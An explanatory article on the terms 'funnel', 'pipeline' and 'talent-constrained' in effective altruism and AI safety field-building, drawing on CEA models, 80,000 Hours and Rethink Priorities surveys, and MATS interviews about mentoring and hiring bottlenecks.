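# Funnel, pipeline and "talent-constrained" in debates about building the AI safety field

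## What "funnel", "pipeline" and "talent-constrained" mean

People trying to enlarge the AI safety field use the terms "funnel", "pipeline" and "talent-constrained" to describe how newcomers reach it and what limits its growth. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Enlarging the field is now a job in its own right, called field-building. Field-builders run courses, fellowships and offices and start new organisations, but leave the research to others. MATS, for example, is a fellowship programme, co-led by Ryan Kidd, that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

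The vocabulary came largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time and money, and then to do it. Its early members thought mostly about donations, and its most distinctive career path was "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. From 2015, the movement's careers advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, argued that skilled people had become scarcer than money. The funnel came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups and runs conferences.

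### The funnel

In sales, a funnel shows how people become customers. Many people take an interest in a kind of product, some read about a particular version, fewer buy it, and a few buy again. CEA's *The funnel model* applies this idea to a community, with deeper involvement in place of the purchase. CEA (2018) presented it to its mailing list that May as one of several simple models, each capturing one facet of the community and hiding others.

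The stages come from a companion piece, CEA's *The Concentric Circles model*, which sorts people by how well they know the ideas, how far they act on them and how much time they spend with the community. The table below summarizes CEA's descriptions, with invented numbers added to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | Who belongs to it | Share arriving from the stage above (invented) | People (invented) |
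|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Have not engaged with effective altruism, but might like it | | 10,000 |
| Followers | Find the ideas plausible after a couple of hours, but do not act on them | 10% | 1,000 |
| Participants | Want to act on the ideas and have spent a couple of days on them | 20% | 200 |
| Contributors | Will make significant sacrifices and have spent weeks or months | 25% | 50 |
| Core | Have given their careers to it, in direct work or by earning to give | 20% | 10 |

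CEA also listed a sixth group, the leadership, whose size it did not try to influence.

The number of people who reach the end of the funnel is the number who enter multiplied by the conversion rate at each stage: 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 10. Doubling any one rate raises the result to 20, as does doubling the audience if the extra people are as interested as the first 10,000. This holds only while the last stage has room. If the core consists of 12 paid research posts, doubling a rate produces 20 candidates but only 12 researchers, and the other eight have prepared for jobs that don't exist. A research field has this limit, but earning to give does not, because anyone with an income can donate.

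Doubling any rate gives the same result, so an organiser cannot use the multiplication to decide which step to work on. CEA's rule was to look for the part of the process that runs least smoothly. For example, a shop with a good payment page but no visitors should work on getting visitors. In 2018 CEA judged that its own weak point was the step from contributors to core, because it thought many contributors were willing and able to work full-time on pressing problems but needed help with skills and contacts.

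The time spent moving people through the funnel matters as much as how smoothly they move. In a guide for student organisers, EA Funds points out that the time it takes to persuade one newcomer that effective altruism might be reasonable could instead go into a detailed career plan for a committed member. With the invented numbers above, a new follower has a 1% chance of reaching the core (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20). A planning session that raises one contributor's chance from 20% to 40% therefore adds as many people to the core, on average, as twenty new followers. This advantage lasts only while there are contributors left to advise, so EA Funds suggests that large groups focus on people already some way down the funnel and that new groups may need to focus on newcomers. It also warns against treating the rates as independent. A watered-down message reaches more people but can spread wrong ideas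 about the movement, so EA Funds usually favours reaching fewer people with a more accurate message.

In a survey reported in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 80,000 Hours asked leaders of EA organisations that year where they thought the process of getting people involved was weakest. The survey divided the process into five stages: reaching people, holding their attention, getting them to take moderate action, turning them into dedicated workers or very large donors, and making the dedicated ones more effective. Each stage stood for the conversion from the one before. Respondents named their top three, worth three, two and one points. Turning moderately engaged people into dedicated ones came first, and making dedicated people more effective came second. The answers were almost the same as those given by 22 people at the previous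 year's leaders' meeting, reported in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), and 80,000 Hours shifted its own material towards the last two stages.

The survey collected opinions and did not measure conversion rates. The respondents also ran organisations that hire from the bottom of the funnel, so they would notice a shortage there soonest. Nine people from animal and anti-poverty charities put the bottleneck further up, at getting people interested and helping them take a first step, such as donating or becoming vegetarian. The weakest stage depends on what an organisation wants from its funnel, and one would expect it to be near the top if a charity's results come from many people each doing a little.

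Agarwalla and Khandelwal made the broader objection that the funnel measures people by what they contribute to the movement and implies that there is one direct route to the centre. They drew on about 22 in-depth interviews, held between July and September 2019, with effective altruists who were considering or making a career change. One interviewee, whom they call Carla, had worked as a technical AI researcher but found that research suited her badly. She felt guilty about leaving a priority path and moved towards therapy work. Another, "Daniel", had hardly any contact with the community. He read about automation on his own, trained as a nurse practitioner because the job seemed safe from it, and planned to give away half his income. He would sit near the top of CEA's funnel if it measured attendance, but near the bottom if it measured sacrifice.

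Agarwalla and Khandelwal name three groups that the funnel leaves out: people who are influenced by the ideas but never join in, active members who will never reach the core, and people who leave. An organiser who counts only progress towards the core may not see why the others are unhappy. CEA had itself distinguished involvement from results, using Bill Gates as its example of someone with enormous impact and little engagement. But the pair quote David Nash, who thought organisers often confused the two.

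Their alternative follows the individual from discovery through learning, exploration and a major life change to long-term retention, by which they mean decisions that still reflect EA thinking after more than five years. It allows several paths between these points. They concede that it is harder to track, and that it does not tell an organiser whom to help first or allow for the fact that some people achieve far more than others. They would keep the funnel for narrower jobs, such as recruiting for an organisation. That seems right, because a fellowship with a fixed purpose can count its applicants, fellows and later hires without claiming to describe a whole movement. Even there, though, someone like Carla who leaves research for good reasons would be counted as a loss.

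### The pipeline

80,000 Hours used "pipeline" for the same five stages that it had asked leaders about, so "funnel" and "pipeline" overlap in meaning. In AI safety, "pipeline" more often means the sequence of courses, fellowships and jobs through which newcomers become working researchers or staff. "Upskilling" is the study or practice that brings someone to the level the next step requires. One example is ARENA, a five-week full-time course in London that teaches machine learning to aspiring alignment researchers. The word "funnel" draws attention to how many people drop out, while "pipeline" draws attention to what has to happen to those who stay and who has the time to do it.

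The fullest early account of such a pipeline going wrong is Michael Aird's *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021), the start of a series of posts on research guided by effective altruist priorities. Aird wrote that there were plenty of important open questions, many people who wanted to work on them and had the skills or could learn them, and funders happy to pay for good work. But new research and new researchers emerged more slowly than anyone wanted, and many questions, many people and much of the money were always left over. Advice, hiring rounds and grant evaluation also used up experienced people's time, newcomers picked unimportant questions, and employers passed over good candidates.

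Aird's most concrete example is Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that received about 665 applications for roughly 10 summer internships. It rejected some candidates it was fairly confident it would have been glad to hire if it had had somewhat more money and management capacity.

Three days later, Aird described the problems with this process in *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* Employers and funders wanted researchers they could trust to work without much training, but often could not identify them among the applicants, a task the movement calls vetting. Applicants could not tell whether they were suitable either. Some who would have done better in another kind of work kept testing their fit and building research skills, which used up their own time and effort and that of everyone who had to assess them. Others would have made good researchers but never applied.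 Trying independent research was an obvious way to find out, but beginners without a mentor tend to choose poor questions, break them down badly and lose motivation. Even impressive research might not lead to a job if the organisation had nobody free to manage a new researcher.

Aird proposed spreading senior people's time more thinly and using it better. He thought many of them would gladly give a beginner one or two half-hour calls or add notes to a shared list of questions. A later post in the series, *Goals we might have when taking actions to improve the EA-aligned research pipeline*, adds training programmes and credentials from outside the movement.

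One commenter questioned the diagnosis, pointing to grantmakers who had played down vetting as the obstacle. Denise Melchin of the Meta Fund had reported only about 12 applications per funding round and thought mentoring and active outreach were scarcer than vetting. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, had often seen people with a vague idea who needed help to sharpen it and find a team. Aird replied that Zabel's remarks were broadly in line with his view and that vetting was still one key constraint. He had not interviewed or surveyed people in the pipeline, which he called a weakness of the series. His account is best read as an informed insider's list of faults that doesn't measure how much each one matters.

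### Talent-constrained

A pipeline can fail because it lacks money or because it lacks people, and the remedies differ. In *Talent or Money?* (2013), Jeff Kaufman asked which of the two limited effective charities, because the answer affects whether a reader should donate to one or work for it. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave the question its standard form in November 2015, in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Todd defines a cause as short of a talent when one more paid worker who has it would advance the cause much further than a donation the size of that worker's salary.

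Todd restated this for economists in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in output that follows from a 1% change in some input. The cause is short of X when

Being "talent-constrained" by talent X means that a given percentage change in X changes output much more than the same percentage change in the funding needed to pay for X at market rates.

Suppose that 10% more machine learning researchers would raise a field's output by 6%, while 10% more money for hiring them would raise it by 1%. The elasticities are 0.6 and 0.1, so the field is talent-constrained with respect to machine learning researchers. It may also have more philosophers than it can use.

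If money turned promptly into suitable workers, the gap would close, since a salary's worth of funding would simply buy the worker. What the definition picks out, then, is difficulty in converting one into the other. Todd said as much: there is always some rate of exchange, but in a talent-constrained cause an employer may have to pay unusually high salaries or wait years while people train. AI safety was one of his examples. Two research centres, he reported, had raised large grants and might not be able to fill their posts, and Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute. Other funders, some of them billionaires, wanted to pay for safety research and did not think that enough able people existed. (Some held back for another reason, a doubt that the research could make progress at all.)

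The EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* explains the same contrast with two imaginary organisations. Both have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year but has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which barely covers its current costs, and has had to turn away several able people who asked for work. A is more talent-constrained and B more funding-constrained. Most real organisations fall somewhere between them. 80,000 Hours observed in November 2018 that some are short of both talent and funding, while others are short of neither and instead lack management capacity or a clear plan. It used the word "bottleneck" for the scarcest resource, the one a field most needs in order to make progress.

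### Why not pay more?

If Organisation A has the money but cannot find the people, why does it not raise its offer until they come? Vipul Naik made this objection in 2014, before Todd's article appeared. An employer who says the right person would be worth several salaries, but advertises only one, may be causing its own shortage. In that case the lack of good applicants proves little, because people decide where to apply partly by what they expect to earn.

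80,000 Hours answered with an example in which ten staff earn equal pay and attracting an eleventh takes a 10% higher salary. To keep pay fair, the employer gives everyone the rise. The wage bill goes from 10 old salaries to 11 × 1.1 = 12.1, so the new hire costs 2.1 old salaries, of which 1.1 pays the new person and 1.0 covers the other ten people's rises. The effect grows with the size of the staff, and with 50 employees the same 10% rise would make the next hire cost 6.1 old salaries.

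The sum is right, but it does not answer the objection. Suppose that Organisation A pays everyone $100,000. The eleventh employee then costs it $210,000 a year. An organisation with $5 million can easily afford that, and it is still a bargain if the hire is worth "much more" than a salary, as Todd's definition requires. The reply also depends on the claim that higher pay would bring in few of the right people.

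Some of the leaders surveyed in 2017 believed this. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would add about 30% to total costs but might increase hiring by only about 10%, an elasticity of 0.2. Another thought that suitable people "just don't really exist". Others worried about resentment among existing staff, or about how high pay would look to donors. One leader maintained that the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic, and so the least likely to come for the money. Jon Behar's *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (2019) disputes this last point, because people who believe equally in a mission may need very different salaries at different stages of their careers. Willingness to work for little is therefore a poor sign of either altruism or fitness for the job, and an employer who relies on it makes its own shortage worse.

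Todd made a better argument in a footnote, about hiring ordinary computer scientists with no interest in AI risk to study it. The questions are vague, nobody can easily say what a good week's progress looks like, and the researchers would struggle to guess which lines of work their employer cares about most. Paying them more wouldn't teach them to judge what is worth doing. This explains why the shortage might persist at high salaries, and why it should ease as a field matures and its problems become easier to specify and check. Xu likewise argued in 2021 that the market for talent works badly and that supply does not rise to meet demand.

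In its 2018 reply, 80,000 Hours still said that an organisation short of people for a particular role should seriously consider raising the salary, though this would not always be right and would seldom solve the whole problem. The organisation would still have to find, test and train a willing and able candidate. A month earlier, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on...*, 80,000 Hours recalled that Y Combinator, a programme for start-up companies, had advised it to hire slowly, because a team that grows fast loses track of what it is doing and has more people who might fall out. One respondent to the 2017 survey doubted that there was any shortage of people who could eventually do the work, and attributed the difficulty to "coming to trust and train people".

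## The 80,000 Hours surveys and the dispute over talent and money

When Todd made his case for 80,000 Hours in 2015, he expected money to grow much faster than the number of people able to use it. Open Philanthropy was then granting tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give away $8 billion. Todd calculated that it would have to spend well over $400 million a year to use up that money, because a 5% return on $8 billion is $400 million. He also thought donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, since many of them had just started well-paid careers. He knew of nothing comparable that would increase the number of people ready to do the work.

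He expected the imbalance to last because any donor can fill a funding gap, while filling a skills gap takes a particular kind of person, who may need years of training and must earn colleagues' trust. In AI safety, Elon Musk had given $10 million, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which was all it thought it needed to add to fund the remaining good proposals.

Todd made two main exceptions. The first was cash transfers to the world's poorest people, which can absorb enormous sums, so anyone who thinks these transfers do the most good should treat money as the limiting factor. The second was factory farming. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators had told him that vegan advocacy charities had plenty of keen volunteers but could not afford to hire them.

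The forecast for Open Philanthropy proved right. Its grants reached $200–300 million a year by 2017, according to Todd's later figures for 80,000 Hours. The forecast for earning to give looks too high. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people who were earning to give, including most of the large donors to movement-building organisations, and in 2017 put their expected growth at 28% a year, or about three and a half times in five years.

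### Asking employers what a hire is worth

Todd had suggested measuring the shortage by asking leaders how they would trade donations against hires. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reports the first attempt, an August 2016 survey of 16 organisations. Twelve of them gave the amount in donations that would make them indifferent between hiring their latest recruit and hiring no one. The median was $307,000. Because the question did not say whether the donations were annual or one-off, 80,000 Hours later widened this to a range of $77,000 to $307,000.

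The same organisations said their managers spent 12% of their time on fundraising and 9% on hiring, which is odd if people were so much scarcer than money. 80,000 Hours noticed this and suggested that employers might think the right candidates did not exist, or might be putting too little effort into looking.

The next two surveys reached 38 people in 2017 and 37 in 2018, most of them at a leaders' meeting in Oakland. They came from organisations such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation), Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours itself. 80,000 Hours asked the 2018 respondents to think of a typical recent hire and name the payment that would leave them no worse off if that employee had to "stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years".

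| Question | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for losing a senior hire for three years (median) | $1.0m | $3.0m |
| Payment for losing a junior hire for three years (median) | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| How constrained by talent, 0–4 (average) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| How constrained by funding, 0–4 (average) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Extra good from twice the funding (median) | 28% | – |
| Extra good from twice the pool of applicants (median) | 40% | – |

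(The 2017 report gave the two ratings as 2.5 and 1.2.)

80,000 Hours called the 2017 and 2018 answers very similar, but the median for senior hires had tripled while the average fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million. With about 25 answers each year, ranging from a few hundred thousand dollars to $20 million, neither change means much. The question had also changed. In 2017, respondents were asked to imagine that the person had not been available to hire for another three years, while in 2018 they were asked to imagine losing someone they had already hired.

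The estimates for doubling agree with the dollar figures in direction but show a much smaller gap between talent and funding. Eighteen people compared three years of twice the funding with three years of twice as many applicants, adjusted for quality. Their median estimate was that the extra applicants would add less than one and a half times as much as the extra funding. The comparison is rough because doubling the applicant pool is not the same as doubling the staff. Taken alone, these answers suggest that both inputs were scarce and that talent was somewhat scarcer.

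In 2018 the leaders said their own organisations most needed people for operations, management and general research, while the movement as a whole most needed experts in government and policy. Nineteen said the movement needed machine learning expertise, up from 14 the year before. Nobody in either year said it needed more people who were extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism. 80,000 Hours also asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to gain one more person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million.

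All of these are quick guesses. 80,000 Hours warned that many respondents had probably given gut reactions, and in 2017 several answered one of the harder questions with 1/x instead of x. Respondents in 2018 may also have remembered the figures published the year before.

### High valuations and few jobs

A senior employee worth $3 million over three years is worth $1 million a year, several times any likely salary. Critics asked why employers who believed this hired so slowly and turned away applicants who looked well qualified.

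In February 2019 one such applicant, writing under a pseudonym, published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The writer had once ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. In a year the writer applied for 20 jobs in grantmaking, movement-building and work on the long-term future, dropped three of the applications partway, and received no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and employers paid for some of that time in only four cases. One application, to the research scholars programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours and ended after the second work test.

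The writer knew several people with similar records and similar results, and admitted that nobody had literally sent the message that rejected applicants heard: "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." This is one person's experience, and it doesn't cover jobs in global health or animal welfare. A commenter who did win a place on the Oxford programme had also spent a lot of time on applications, about 100 hours in 2018.

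80,000 Hours returned to the puzzle in May 2019. It estimated that only about 20 to 40 jobs a year opened at these organisations and that fewer than one application in ten succeeded. Its *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* offers four explanations for the high figures.

The simplest explanation is that the leaders were wrong, which 80,000 Hours thought quite likely. A manager can easily picture losing a colleague, but not all the ways the team would adapt or everything the money could buy. Leaders may also overrate their own choices. Other errors would lead them to undervalue a recruit, such as forgetting that a junior hire might one day manage others.

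Another possibility is that candidates for the same job differ greatly in what they add once an employer has counted the cost of managing them. Suppose that each new employee takes up 10% of a manager's time and that this time is worth $100,000 a year. Candidate A would produce $150,000 of value a year, B $110,000 and C $100,000. After subtracting the management time, A adds $50,000, B $10,000 and C nothing. A produces only 36% more than B but is worth five times as much to the employer, who has little reason to hire B and none to hire C. (The example leaves salaries out.)

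This explains why the employer values A highly and still rejects able people. It also shows that management time is scarce. If the same management time cost $50,000, the three candidates would add $100,000, $60,000 and $50,000, and all of them might be worth hiring.

The high figures might also come from easy fundraising. An organisation that can raise whatever it needs has little use for another million dollars, so it will name a huge sum for almost anybody. In that case its answer reflects how little it values extra donations, and the employee may not be exceptional. Respondents could have imagined passing the money on to a needier group, but the question did not prompt them to.

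Finally, the employee in the question has already been hired and trained. If a hiring round takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000, someone who has passed it is worth $100,000 more than an equally good candidate who hasn't. Even a careful selection process can be slow. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that when it recruited research analysts in 2018, it usually couldn't tell who would fit until about two months into an in-office trial.

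80,000 Hours did not know how much each explanation contributed. It still took the answers as evidence that leaders valued their recent hires very highly, plausibly more than a six-figure donation every year, but it advised readers not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career. It also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers either a new applicant or a sum to spend on any good cause. That wording would address easy fundraising, because the money could go elsewhere, and sunk hiring costs, because the employer would not yet have chosen the applicant.

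By then 80,000 Hours had retreated from the phrase "talent gap". In November 2018 it published a list of nine misconceptions about the term and accepted part of the blame for them. It now said that fields usually lack people with specific skills rather than talent in general. In AI these included machine learning researchers who understood safety and could define a new line of work, people able to run a non-profit with fewer than 50 staff, and policy experts who could take influential government posts. Most applicants still have little hope of being hired, because such a shortage arises from requirements that few people meet. If employers normally accept 1–10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire will still accept only 3–30%.

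It also conceded that shortages can pass quickly. Some jobs that would have been hard to fill two years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. In April 2019 it added notes to its 2015, 2017 and 2018 articles, warning that the articles might mislead anyone who had not read the clarification. It still advised that people who fit one of these specific needs should usually try to meet it before considering earning to give.

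### Different causes, or too few people to judge projects

*"EA" doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* takes the rival view that the movement had no single balance of talent and money, and gives rough estimates for each cause. Work on poverty needed about 10 more people and another $86 million, equivalent to 1,720 donors each giving half of a $100,000 salary. AI work needed about 50 more people but hardly any more money, and animal charities needed at least 100 more people. The author had little confidence in the exact numbers, and one commenter objected that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute worked on AI and was short of funds.

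The animal estimate contradicts the exception Todd made in 2015. A commenter explained the change by quoting Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal grants and had said in September 2017 that money used to be the larger gap, but that this had "really flipped" after Open Philanthropy and other donors arrived. One large funder could thus change a cause's main shortage from money to talent in about two years, less time than many people need to retrain. Another commenter thought that low pay caused much of the remaining talent shortage, which would make it a funding problem.

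*EA is vetting-constrained*, published anonymously in March 2019, proposed that the shortage was in the capacity to judge whom to fund. According to the writer, there were billions of dollars, a surplus of able people, and at least 10 to 20 young organisations that would gladly have used the money to hire them. Grantmakers had too little time to vet these organisations, so they funded established groups that needed money least. One new organisation had approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which repeatedly postponed its decision and said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. The writer acknowledged that high standards might be part of the explanation, and stayed anonymous to avoid harming projects that needed these funders.

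The grantmakers who replied did not quite accept this. Melchin's account of the Meta Fund, which supports movement-building, fits the theory badly because the fund had time to examine more applications than it received. It funded about a quarter of those it received and was reasonably sure that half were not good enough. The rest were borderline, and closer study usually confirmed the first impression. Zabel called the vetting theory "somewhat directionally correct". Open Philanthropy had already made many of the easy grants, and each new one took more work, whether that meant checking it, advising an inexperienced team or steering the project in a more useful direction. She thought lowering the standard would do harm, but did not explain why.

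The two accounts concern different kinds of project. The Meta Fund's committee could judge movement-building proposals itself, but a new group working on AI needs a reviewer who knows the subject. Another commenter observed that grantmakers without this knowledge had to consult a few busy experts, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect. The same experts also spend time advising founders.

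### Money and people since 2019

In the 2019 leaders' survey, respondents gave AI safety roughly a quarter of the movement's resources, about the same share as leaders would give it five years later. The amount of money available changed far more. In July 2021 Todd estimated for 80,000 Hours that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, up from about $10 billion in 2015. He put the movement's active members at about 7,400, about 2,600 of them highly committed. Todd made most of these estimates off the top of his head, but it was clear enough that money, growing by about 37% a year, had grown faster than the number of people.

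Todd illustrated this with rounded, partly invented numbers. If donors employ 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, the wage bill is $225 million a year. A $50 billion fund yielding 2% provides $1 billion a year, which leaves $775 million unspent. The same calculation for 2015 left $125 million. He concluded that the movement now needed people who could think of large projects, run them or evaluate grants. Jobs below that level were still hard to get. His count of advertisements suggested about 240 such jobs a year, for perhaps 1,000 early-career members looking for one.

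Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, accounted for $39 billion of the total. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. It went bankrupt in November 2022, and the money it had promised disappeared. On Todd's figures, even if half of the $50 billion had gone, the remaining income of $500 million would have been more than twice the wage bill. But his calculation pools all donors' money. An organisation whose main funder has failed may be short of money until another steps in, even if other donors still have billions invested.

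By 2024 leaders saw many uses for more money. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered 25 people, most from groups that build up or fund the movement. By their estimates, their organisations could together have used another $86 million over the next year before extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as current spending. They rated leadership and strategy the most valuable skill, at 6.8 out of 7. The forum's organisers had picked attendees partly for their work on branding and funding, which may have raised the interest in money.

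Rethink Priorities also fixed the question about hires by asking separately about the best applicant, the second best and an empty post. On average, respondents estimated that leaving a junior post empty would cost their organisation $272,000, while taking the second choice would cost $89,000. For senior posts the figures were $1.45 million and $455,000. The median value of a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of a hire. That is close to candidate B's position. Some respondents still found the questions too difficult.

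Funding for AI safety has since grown quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives best guesses based on public information. It estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million in 2025 and is expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Over the same period, the estimates rise from $60 million to $350 million for Longview Philanthropy and from nothing to $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient's growth may be smaller than it looks, because its 2025 figure includes only public grants.

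Much more money may follow. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that Anthropic's seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at its November listing price. That is more than twice Todd's 2021 total for the whole movement, though not all of it is meant for AI safety. Many employees may also become large donors, but they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. As The Next Web pointed out, founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies. This dependence is a serious weakness, as the collapse of FTX showed.

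For now, Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff. In May 2026 it extended the deadline of a hiring round because too few people had applied. Its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

One reader complained that appeals like this lead thousands of clever people to apply and the employer then rejects them all. The reader also named five organisations that could each use another $10 million immediately. Coefficient replied that some good groups wait because nobody has had time to reassess them, while others want money from a different donor or would spend any extra on less valuable work. It was willing to hire people straight from university as grantmakers, but only a limited number until it had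 more experienced staff to manage them.

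## Mentors and research leaders as the limit on AI safety hiring

Coefficient Giving can take on only a few inexperienced grantmakers at a time because someone has to manage them. Research organisations describe the same difficulty. In 2019, Melchin called mentoring scarcer than vetting. A new researcher needs someone who can tell a promising question from a dull one and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Few people in AI safety can do this, and each can do it well for only a handful of juniors.

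### How supervision limits the number of places

The number of junior places is the number of senior researchers multiplied by the number of juniors each can supervise well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 50 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors well, giving it 150 places. If 400 qualified people apply, 37.5% get in. If better courses raise the number of qualified applicants to 800, there are still 150 places, and the share of applicants who get in falls to 18.75%.

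The extra applicants help if employers can pick out the best 150 of the 800, who are probably better than the best 150 of the 400. But if a senior researcher spends an hour on each application, the extra 400 take each of the 50 senior researchers a full working day.

Places increase when juniors become mentors. Suppose each place lasts a year, after which one junior in ten becomes a mentor and the others leave the field or move to jobs in which they supervise no one. Then 15 of the 150 juniors become mentors, so the next year there are 65 mentors and 195 places. The growth rate is the number of juniors per mentor times the share who become mentors, which is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, or 30% a year. At that rate the field has room for 400 juniors after four years and 800 after seven.

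To grow faster, the field might give every mentor a fourth junior, which would create 50 places at once. But suppose this stretches mentors so far that only one junior in twenty later becomes a mentor. Growth in the number of mentors then falls to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, or 20% a year.

| Years from now | Places with three juniors per mentor, one in ten becoming mentors | Places with four juniors per mentor, one in twenty becoming mentors |
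|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 195 | 240 |
| 2 | 254 | 288 |
| 3 | 330 | 346 |
| 4 | 428 | 415 |

The field with four juniors per mentor is ahead for the first three years and behind after that. No one knows whether a fourth junior would do so much harm, and if juniors need several years to become mentors, both fields grow more slowly.

### What MATS found in 2024

MATS had often heard that AI safety lacked research leaders more than anything else. To check this, it held 31 anonymous interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) concluded that the claim was only partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that needed more leaders, and even they often valued people skills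 over strategic insight. Most small organisations had formed around a founder's ideas and already had plenty to work on.

The report describes three types of worker, though experienced people often fit more than one:

- **Connectors** originate research agendas. They link theory to current experiments and decide what to test from their own understanding of the problem. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, two well-known alignment researchers, are examples.
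- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one, often within an agenda that someone else started. The main example is Ethan Perez.
- **Amplifiers** understand the technical work well enough to be useful researchers, but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating.

The interviewees' needs depended on the size and kind of organisation.

| Organisation | Most wanted | Next | Reason |
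|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | They have a backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founders supply the ideas and the management |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | They need managers as they approach 20 people |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer a few established directions to many new ones |

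Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

Few employers wanted inexperienced Connectors, yet many people who hoped to become Connectors applied to MATS. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Connectors also take the most senior time to train, because they learn largely by arguing with experts, whose time is scarce. Iterators become useful sooner, although someone from outside the field may need six months or more of upskilling. MATS decided to favour Iterators in admissions, avoid screening out Amplifiers, and judge Connectors less by what they produced during its ten-week research phase.

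A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, disputed the ranking for large companies. The team considered managers its most important hires and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth, though it also depended heavily on research engineers. One of the MATS authors replied that an employer can need managers badly without needing many of them. The author argued that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and accounts for about half of the team's output, making the manager "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees. Many interviewees had asked for staff in roughly this proportion, such as 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

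This reply removes most of the disagreement, but it also means the ranking is a poor guide to an individual's career. A training programme that follows the ranking should admit about five Iterators for every Amplifier. But someone equally suited to both roles would contribute more as an Amplifier, if a manager is worth several other employees. The author's estimate applies only if the employer needs the manager in order to hire the extra Iterators, and can find those Iterators once the manager has joined.

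Another commenter said that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation built on one person's agenda has little use for a rival agenda, even if the field would benefit from one. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

The same problem affects any study based on interviews with employers. Employers know which jobs they would fill now and what slows their own work, but they cannot speak for organisations that don't exist yet, and they may never learn how good the people they rejected would have been. MATS also has a stake in the answer, since it provides mentoring and relies on donors who think mentoring is scarce.

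### The shortage of supervisors in late 2025

MATS returned to the question in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most worked on technical safety and a few on policy. Teichman presented the results as a summary of impressions, without counts, but concluded more firmly than the 2024 report that senior people were in short supply. Even organisations with money could take on only so many juniors before the quality of supervision fell. They therefore looked for people who could contribute immediately and set their own direction, because these hires wouldn't add to the supervision load.

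BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, similarly found in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that employers most wanted people who could own and lead a piece of work. These organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries at large technology companies, so limited funding may partly explain their shortage of experienced people.

Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's study could have supervised more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

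Employers with little time to supervise are especially wary of a bad hire, so they look for someone a trusted colleague has already worked with. Teichman found that employers learned more from such a colleague's reference than from qualifications, interviews or even publications. Fellowships are useful to employers largely because a mentor has watched the fellow work for months. A shortage of mentors can therefore hold applicants back twice. In the invented example, 150 of the 400 applicants get a mentor and perhaps a good reference. The other 250 get neither, and may look weaker the next time they apply even if they were just as able.

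One suggested remedy was a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering qualities such as independence and research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and scope them well without guidance). Employers had learned to ignore ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". The new evaluations would take little time, but they would help only if mentors were willing to write unflattering ones.

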